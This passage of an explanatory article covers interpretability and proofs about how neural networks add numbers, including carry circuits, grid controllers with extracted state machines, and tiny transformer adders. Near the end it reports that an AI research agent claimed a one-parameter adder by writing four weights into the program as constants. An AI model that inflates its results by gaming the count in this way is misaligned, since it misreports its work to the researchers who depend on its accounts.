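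The stored facts about last digits are more general than answers to particular sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as we would expect if the model were adding last digits.

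Lindsey and colleagues first study an imperfect but more interpretable copy of the model, then test their findings on the original. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Heuristics or a method of remainders?

Partial rules can combine into an exact procedure, as they do in the Pizza networks. If a model always computes the sum's remainder after division by 100 correctly, and its estimate of the sum is always off by less than 50, combining the two will always give the right answer.

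But a fixed set of circles can distinguish only a limited range of numbers, and beyond that range the model depends on its estimate of size. The procedure is therefore at best an addition algorithm that is correct for every sum within a limit, like a processor's adding circuit. The models studied here fall short of that, since GPT-J got almost a fifth of the two-digit sums wrong.

The two accounts make different predictions about larger numbers. If a model has separate rules for separate ranges of results, such as 150 to 180, it needs new rules for each new range, and we would expect gaps where the training data contained few examples. If it uses remainders, the neurons with short periods should keep repeating their patterns, and the last digit should stay right even when the size is wrong. The change to larger numbers may not be smooth, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's representation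 of size jumps at 100.

Wrong answers could also help. The table gives examples for 623 + 214 = 837, a sum without carries:

| Method | Typical fault | Possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heuristics | Some rules fail while others hold | 832, which has the right remainder for 5 but is even |
| Last digit and rough size | The estimate is off by more than 5 | 827 or 847 |
| Remainders up to period 100 and rough size | The estimate is off by more than 50 | 737 or 937 |
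| Separate digit circuits | One digit is wrong | 867 |

A single wrong answer would prove little, because 827 could also come from a fault in the tens circuit. A tester would need to check whether most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Sums without carries are useful for this because a dropped carry also makes an answer 10 or 100 too low.

The reuse of the 28 neurons for months, weekdays and hours is the best evidence so far that a language model has more than a loose collection of rules. For Llama-3.1-8B, "a noisy calculation with remainders" seems a better description than "a bag of heuristics". It is less clear whether the description holds for other models or operations, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix explained multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5 less well than it explained addition.

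### The limit of one token

Most of these studies use numbers and answers that fit into one token, usually with no more than three digits. That makes the internals easier to study but removes much of what makes addition difficult. On sums this short, as on Kruthoff's three-digit sums, an adder with a two-column window would make no errors. The model also never has to write a high digit before working out the lower ones.

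Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently. Baeumel and colleagues examined one such model, Gemma 2 9B. Just before it wrote the hundreds digit, most neurons in the late layers responded to the hundreds column, and a smaller, shorter-lived group responded to the tens. Baeumel and colleagues found no group that responded to the ones. This fits the one-column lookahead that explains many carry errors in these models.

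### Attention heads that carry

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, studied carrying directly in three models that read and write one digit at a time. They used pairs of nearly identical additions whose answers have different first digits, such as 13337 + 16663 = 30000 and 13337 + 16662 = 29999. The first addition has a carry that starts in the ones column and passes through the next three columns to reach the first digit, while the second has no carry.

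Patching revealed a few attention heads in the middle and later layers that pass on information about carries. In Mistral-7B, patching one of these heads could change the probability of the correct digit by about 50 percentage points when the carry came from the next column, but the largest effect was about 2 points when it came from two columns away.

The models' accuracy shows the same limit:

| Model | Carry from the next column | Carry from four columns away | Four similar columns, but no carry |
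|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 30.0% | 80.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 48.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 80.6% | 37.3% |

If a model did not distinguish between the last two kinds of sum, it would add a carry equally often in both, and its two scores could total at most 100%. The scores total 92% for Llama2-7B, 110% for Mistral-7B and 118% for Gemma-7B, so the latter two models probably had a little information about the distant carry. Otherwise, Mistral-7B mostly answered as if no carry would arrive, as the window-limited adder does, while Gemma-7B mostly answered as if one would.

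The heads are necessary for short carries. When Wang and colleagues stopped the two most important heads in Gemma-7B from reading the column where the carry starts, accuracy on carries from the next column fell from 99.3% to 1.5%. Most of the wrong answers were correct except for the missing carry. Adding digits and carrying are therefore largely separate processes in these models, as patching the digit circuits also suggested.

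The researchers then tried to repair the carrying without further training. For each digit, a program worked out whether a carry was coming and where it started. If there was a carry, the program made the relevant heads attend more to the column where it started, and if there was none, it stopped them from attending to the next column. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%.

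This improvement is good evidence that the heads affect carrying, but it does not show that the model can find distant carries, because the program found them. Even with this help, the model got most 20-digit sums wrong, and its accuracy was close to zero at 60 digits. Many of the remaining errors came from adding together digits from different columns, which the program was not designed to correct.

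Wang and colleagues produced a better mechanism in another model, Gemma2-2B, by training it further on a mixture that contained many long carry chains. The model developed one attention head that gathers the digits of each column before the equals sign, and another that attends directly to the column where the carry starts. After training on carries from up to ten columns away, it got 91.7% of the ten-column cases right. Disabling either head reduced this to about 54% but left accuracy on carries from the next column intact. Accuracy dropped sharply on carries from further away than any in training.

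## Extracting a program and proving it correct

A proof can cover every sum of any length, while tests and patching experiments cover only the sums a researcher tries. But most networks have too many possible internal states to check one by one, so researchers have proved correctness mainly for networks built so that checking a finite list of cases is enough for a proof.

### A network that calls itself

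*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) uses a Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a recurrent network that runs small programs from a fixed library. For example, one program adds a column and another moves one column to the left. The network works on a scratch pad with four rows, for the two numbers, the carries and the answer. At each step, it receives one cell from each row and either selects the next program or ends the current one. Ordinary software writes to the pad and moves between columns.

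The software resets the network's memory to zero whenever a program starts and restores the earlier memory when the program ends. In the original design, the main addition program loops over the columns, so the memory keeps changing throughout the sum. By column 5,000, the memory might be in a state that no test has reached. Cai and colleagues instead trained the network to call the addition program again after each column. Each call starts with the memory at zero, so what the network does in one column cannot depend on how many columns came before.

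A call involves at most two neighbouring columns, which can be filled in only finitely many ways. Cai and colleagues constructed 20,181 sums that cover every case, assuming that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros. Two columns can hold 10,000 combinations of digits, each with or without an incoming carry, which gives 20,000 cases. Adding the 100 one-digit sums and the 81 ways for a leftmost column of nonzero digits to receive a carry gives 20,181. The network took the right steps on all of these sums, so under the same assumptions it adds numbers of any length correctly.

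This proof applies to the network itself, including its rounding errors, because every call in a longer sum repeats a calculation the researchers have already checked. But it assumes that the surrounding software works.

Both versions were trained on 200 examples with numbers of up to three digits, and both got every sum right in tests of up to 5,000 digits. The looping version may well be correct too, but checking two columns at a time cannot prove it.

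When both versions trained on only five one-digit sums, the recursive network could add long numbers whose columns all came from those sums, but the looping network failed. For example, after training on 8 + 2 and 2 + 3, the recursive network could add 822 + 233.

The recursive network's training examples recorded every program call, including the calls that restart the addition program, so the researchers supplied the structure their proof depends on.

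### A controller on an unbounded grid

In November 2026, Papazov and colleagues proved similar results with less help in training. They write a problem such as 47+85 on an unlimited grid and place a small network, the *controller*, on one cell. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in its cell, replaces it, and moves one cell or stops. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot multiply long numbers in one pass over the digits, but this controller can use the grid as extra memory.

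The controller's own memory is a list of numbers, h. For each symbol x it can read, it has a matrix A[x] that updates the memory:

h_t = A[x_t] h_(t−1).

The controller multiplies the old memory by two more matrices, B[x_t] and C[x_t], to score each symbol it could write and each move it could make. It then chooses the symbol and the move with the highest scores.

A simpler, hypothetical controller that reads a whole binary column at once shows how this can carry. Its memory is (1, 0) for "no carry" and (0, 1) for "carry". Multiplying by the matrix for 1 + 1 should turn either state into (0, 1), and multiplying by the matrix for 0 + 0 should turn either into (1, 0). The matrix for 0 + 1 should leave the memory unchanged, so a carry can pass through any number of 0 + 1 columns.

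The training examples come from the *expert*, a handwritten program that does schoolbook addition or multiplication on the grid. They show the symbol the expert reads at each step, the symbol it writes and its next move, but not its internal state. The controller therefore has to learn what to remember between steps. The table gives the details for the main controllers:

| Task | Examples in training | Longest numbers in training | Weights | Longest numbers passed |
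|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |

The last column gives the greatest lengths the researchers tried. Not every training run succeeded at those lengths, and the results depended on how the learning rate changed during training. Two standard kinds of recurrent network also passed at these lengths in binary, so the success does not depend on this design.

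### What the length tests could miss

At each length, the controller had to match the expert's every action on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 444...4 and 777...7. The test included the repeated-digit pairs because the Neural GPU had failed on numbers like these. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes 50,070,010 steps, or about 10,000 per column, because the controller has to move from one number to the other and back.

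The repeated digits are a hard test of memory, because the controller applies the same matrix thousands of times in a row and small errors could build up. But they are a poor test of carrying in addition, because all the columns are alike and no carry has to pass through a propagating column. A window-limited adder with a one-column window would therefore get every sum right.

The random pairs don't fill this gap. Ten random sums with 5,000 digits contain about 50,000 columns, and an adder with a six-column window would get all ten right about 98% of the time. Matching each of the expert's actions is stronger evidence than getting the answers right, but the tests could still miss a rare fault in carrying.

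Papazov and colleagues also show that the training examples cannot determine the algorithm. They built faulty controllers for binary arithmetic that match the expert on every problem within the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. These need only 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, compared with the expert's 11 and 32. Some of the trained networks were large enough to behave like the faulty controllers, but in each group of six larger networks, five passed the longest tests. Training therefore seems to favour the general solution, although nobody has fully explained why. Starting training from matrices that leave the memory unchanged may help.

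The researchers also prove that no algorithm can calculate a test length that is always sufficient for such controllers, just as none can for the more capable transformers. A proof of correctness has to use the structure of the particular controller.

### From the network to a discrete machine

A trained controller's memory can take an enormous number of values, but a correct procedure needs only a few states. Papazov and colleagues recover these states in two ways.

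One is to group similar memory values:

1. Run the controller on random problems and record its memory at every step.
2. Link any two memory values that are closer than some distance ε, and treat each linked group as one state.
3. For each state and symbol, record which state comes next.
4. If a symbol leads from one state to several, merge those states.
5. If merging produces a contradiction, halve ε and start again.

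This process never uses the expert's internal states. In the example shown, the resulting machine stopped changing after 23 recorded runs. Combinations of state and symbol that never occurred remain undefined.

The other method changes the training so that each column of a matrix holds the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the others. A penalty of 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities pushes them towards 0 or 1. The penalty is 0.5 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and zero for 1 and 0. The researchers gradually increase the weight of the penalty, then keep only the most probable next state in each column. This worked for binary arithmetic, but networks trained this way could not learn even small sets of decimal examples.

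To prove that an extracted machine is correct, the researchers match its states to stages of the expert's procedure. They show that the machine and the procedure start in a matching pair, and that from any matching pair they take the same action and reach a matching pair again. By induction, they take the same actions on every problem, however long, and stop at the same time. The machine may have more or fewer states than the procedure has stages, as long as the matching covers every situation that can occur.

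GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. A program also checks the finite list of transitions. The proofs cover addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, for numbers of any length, including those of unequal length or with leading zeros. They therefore rule out every window-limited adder, which the tests could not do.

The method also works beyond arithmetic. The researchers trained a controller to run other programs written on the grid and proved that the extracted machines correctly simulate every Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) that works on binary inputs.

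### How far the proof covers the network

The proof applies to the extracted machine. It applies to the original network only if the network always behaves as the machine does, a claim that Papazov and colleagues support with experiments rather than a proof.

For machines obtained by grouping memory values, they assume that no further run would change the machine. For the networks with probabilities, they assume that the memory always stays within a distance ε of the exact state it should represent. Let μ be the smallest lead of the correct action's score over any other score, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in a score. The network then always chooses the correct action if

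μ > ε + 2ρ.

Rounding counts twice because it can lower the correct score and raise a competing one.

The difficulty is showing that ε stays small forever. After the penalty, the second most probable state in a column typically had a probability of around 10^-7. If that much of the memory leaked into a wrong state at every step and nothing corrected it, half would be in the wrong state after about seven million steps. Adding two rows of 5,000 nines takes seven times as many steps. Some steps do remove such errors. In the two-state example, reading 1 + 1 sets the memory to "carry" whatever it contained before. A full proof would have to show that these corrections always happen before the errors grow too large.

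Cai and colleagues did not have this problem, because their network's memory resets at every call. Someone who needs a guarantee can run the extracted machine instead of the network. Proving the machine correct and matching it to the network over tens of millions of steps gives very strong evidence of what the network learned, though not a proof about the network.

### The cost of showing the steps

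These controllers learned from step-by-step records of the procedure, whereas the Neural GPU learned only from problems and answers. Each record contains many correct steps, so the difference between the controllers' 25 examples and the Neural GPU's roughly 200,000 is much less impressive than it looks.

The result shows that ordinary training can recover an exact algorithm from the algorithm's visible actions, but not that a network trained on sums and answers will find one. The proofs also depend on a small controller that works one symbol at a time, and nobody has a comparable way to extract a complete addition program from a large language model.

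### Guarantees from a known mechanism

A proof can also guarantee a minimum accuracy instead of showing that a network is always right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The task is not addition, but its 64^4 possible inputs (about 17 million) are few enough that the researchers could compare the proven minimums with the true accuracy.

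The transformers give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy what they attend to. The researchers used this to avoid checking every input. For example, one proof replaces each list of four numbers with simpler lists that contain at most three different numbers, and assumes the least favourable order. If the transformer is right on all the simpler lists, it must be right on the original.

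| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the description of the mechanism isn't perfect. For instance, switching off the part of attention that depends on position hardly changed the transformers' accuracy, but a proof has to allow for the worst effect that any part left out of the description could have. Gross and colleagues found that these allowances add up quickly, even when the actual effects are small.

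An important advantage of this method over other ways of testing an explanation is that a wrong explanation can lead only to a weak guarantee, never a false one, because the calculation gives a valid minimum for any weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, with better explanations giving higher guarantees or shorter proofs. Several explanations may still fit, but the proofs show which of them are good enough to support a guarantee.

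*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies this approach to the networks that add on a circle. It points out that Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the neurons produce scores that match their formulas. Zhong and colleagues had described the neurons' outputs by going through all the inputs, so their description is as long as the original calculation. The 2024 paper instead interprets the neurons as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up small pieces.

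For addition modulo 113, a shorter proof than checking every input isn't needed to establish accuracy, because a computer can quickly check all 12,769 pairs. Shorter proofs matter when there are too many inputs to check, as with the 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. A guarantee of 95% accuracy would still be consistent with a heuristic. To show that a network is always right within its range, the proof has to guarantee 100% accuracy.

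### An adder with five parameters

If a network is small enough, a person can work through the proof directly. In AdderBoard, a public contest run by the researcher Papailiopoulos, entrants compete to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99% right on a test of 10,000 random sums and ten special cases, which include the longest carry chains. Trained transformers and those with weights set by hand compete separately.

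The 99% threshold is too low to rule out a heuristic. An adder limited to a three-column window would get about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right, and it would meet the threshold even if it failed all ten special cases. A perfect score is much better evidence, but an adder with a six-column window would get all 10,000 random sums right about 98% of the time. If it also had a special rule for rows of nines, it might pass the special cases too.

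Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a transformer with only five parameters (adjustable numbers) that got all 10,010 sums right, and did so again with two other sets of random sums. An AI research agent designed it in eight minutes and set the weights itself, without any training. The digits come lowest first, with a zero after each number:

| Parameter | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
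| ω | 2π/10 | Places the ten digits evenly around a circle |
| λ | 60 | Makes attention concentrate on one column |
| g | 2 | Turns the average of two digits into their sum |
| β | 1.5ω | Sets the threshold for a carry |
| κ | 30 | Makes the decision to carry sharp |

The code for each token's position repeats every 11 tokens, so all digits in a column get the same code. One attention head averages the two digits of the current column, a and b, and multiplying this average by g gives a + b. Another head attends to the previous column, where the digits sum to s and the network has already written the answer digit o, and calculates (s − o)/3.

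This value shows whether to carry. If the previous column was 7 + 5, for example, the network wrote 2 or 3, depending on whether that column received a carry. So s − o is 10 or 9. In a column that produces no carry, s − o is 0 or −1. After division by 3, the value is at least 3 if there is a carry and at most 0 if there isn't, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them easily. With c for the carry, the network gives each possible digit k the score

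cos(2π(a + b + c − k)/10),

which is highest when k is the last digit of a + b + c.

We can now argue that the network is right on every pair of ten-digit numbers. The zero after each number ensures that the first column has no incoming carry and creates an eleventh column for the last carry. If the digits so far are correct, the network finds the correct carry and writes the next digit correctly. By induction, the whole answer is correct.

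The proof must also account for attention to digits in other columns. If attention follows the usual formula, with scores of λ times the cosine of the angle between two position codes, each digit in a neighbouring column gets about 1/14,000 as much weight as a digit in the right one. That changes a + b by less than a hundredth, and an error would require a change of about a half. Inspecting the five parameters is therefore enough to check all 10^20 pairs. Testing 30,000 random sums without finding an error would only limit the error rate to about 0.01%.

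Inspection also shows that the network cannot match the columns of longer numbers, because its position codes repeat after 11 tokens. To handle 100-digit numbers, the codes would have to repeat every 101 tokens. Neighbouring codes would then be so similar that, with λ still at 60, a digit in the next column would get 89% as much weight as one in the correct column. The rule for carrying works at any length, but the network is exact only within a range, like a processor's adding circuit.

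The figure of five parameters also depends on how they are counted. AdderBoard doesn't count fixed position codes, although this adder relies on them entirely to match columns. In a later session, the agent claimed a one-parameter adder after writing four of the weights into the program as constants. Ganesan used a stricter count, which brought the total back to five.

Nobody trained this network, so it shows that a tiny transformer can add but not that training would find such a solution. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a 57-parameter transformer that also got all 10,010 sums right. Training on many more sums with long carries made success much more reliable. In slightly larger versions, all three seeds succeeded, compared with about one in ten under an earlier training schedule.

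The two networks have the same score, but the evidence for the trained one is weaker. Zarechnev used the same benchmark throughout twelve rounds of shrinking the network, so the benchmark was no longer a fresh test. The learned weights do not have simple values such as 2π/10. To prove that this network is always right, one would have to work out how it carries and show that its approximations never combine to produce a wrong digit.
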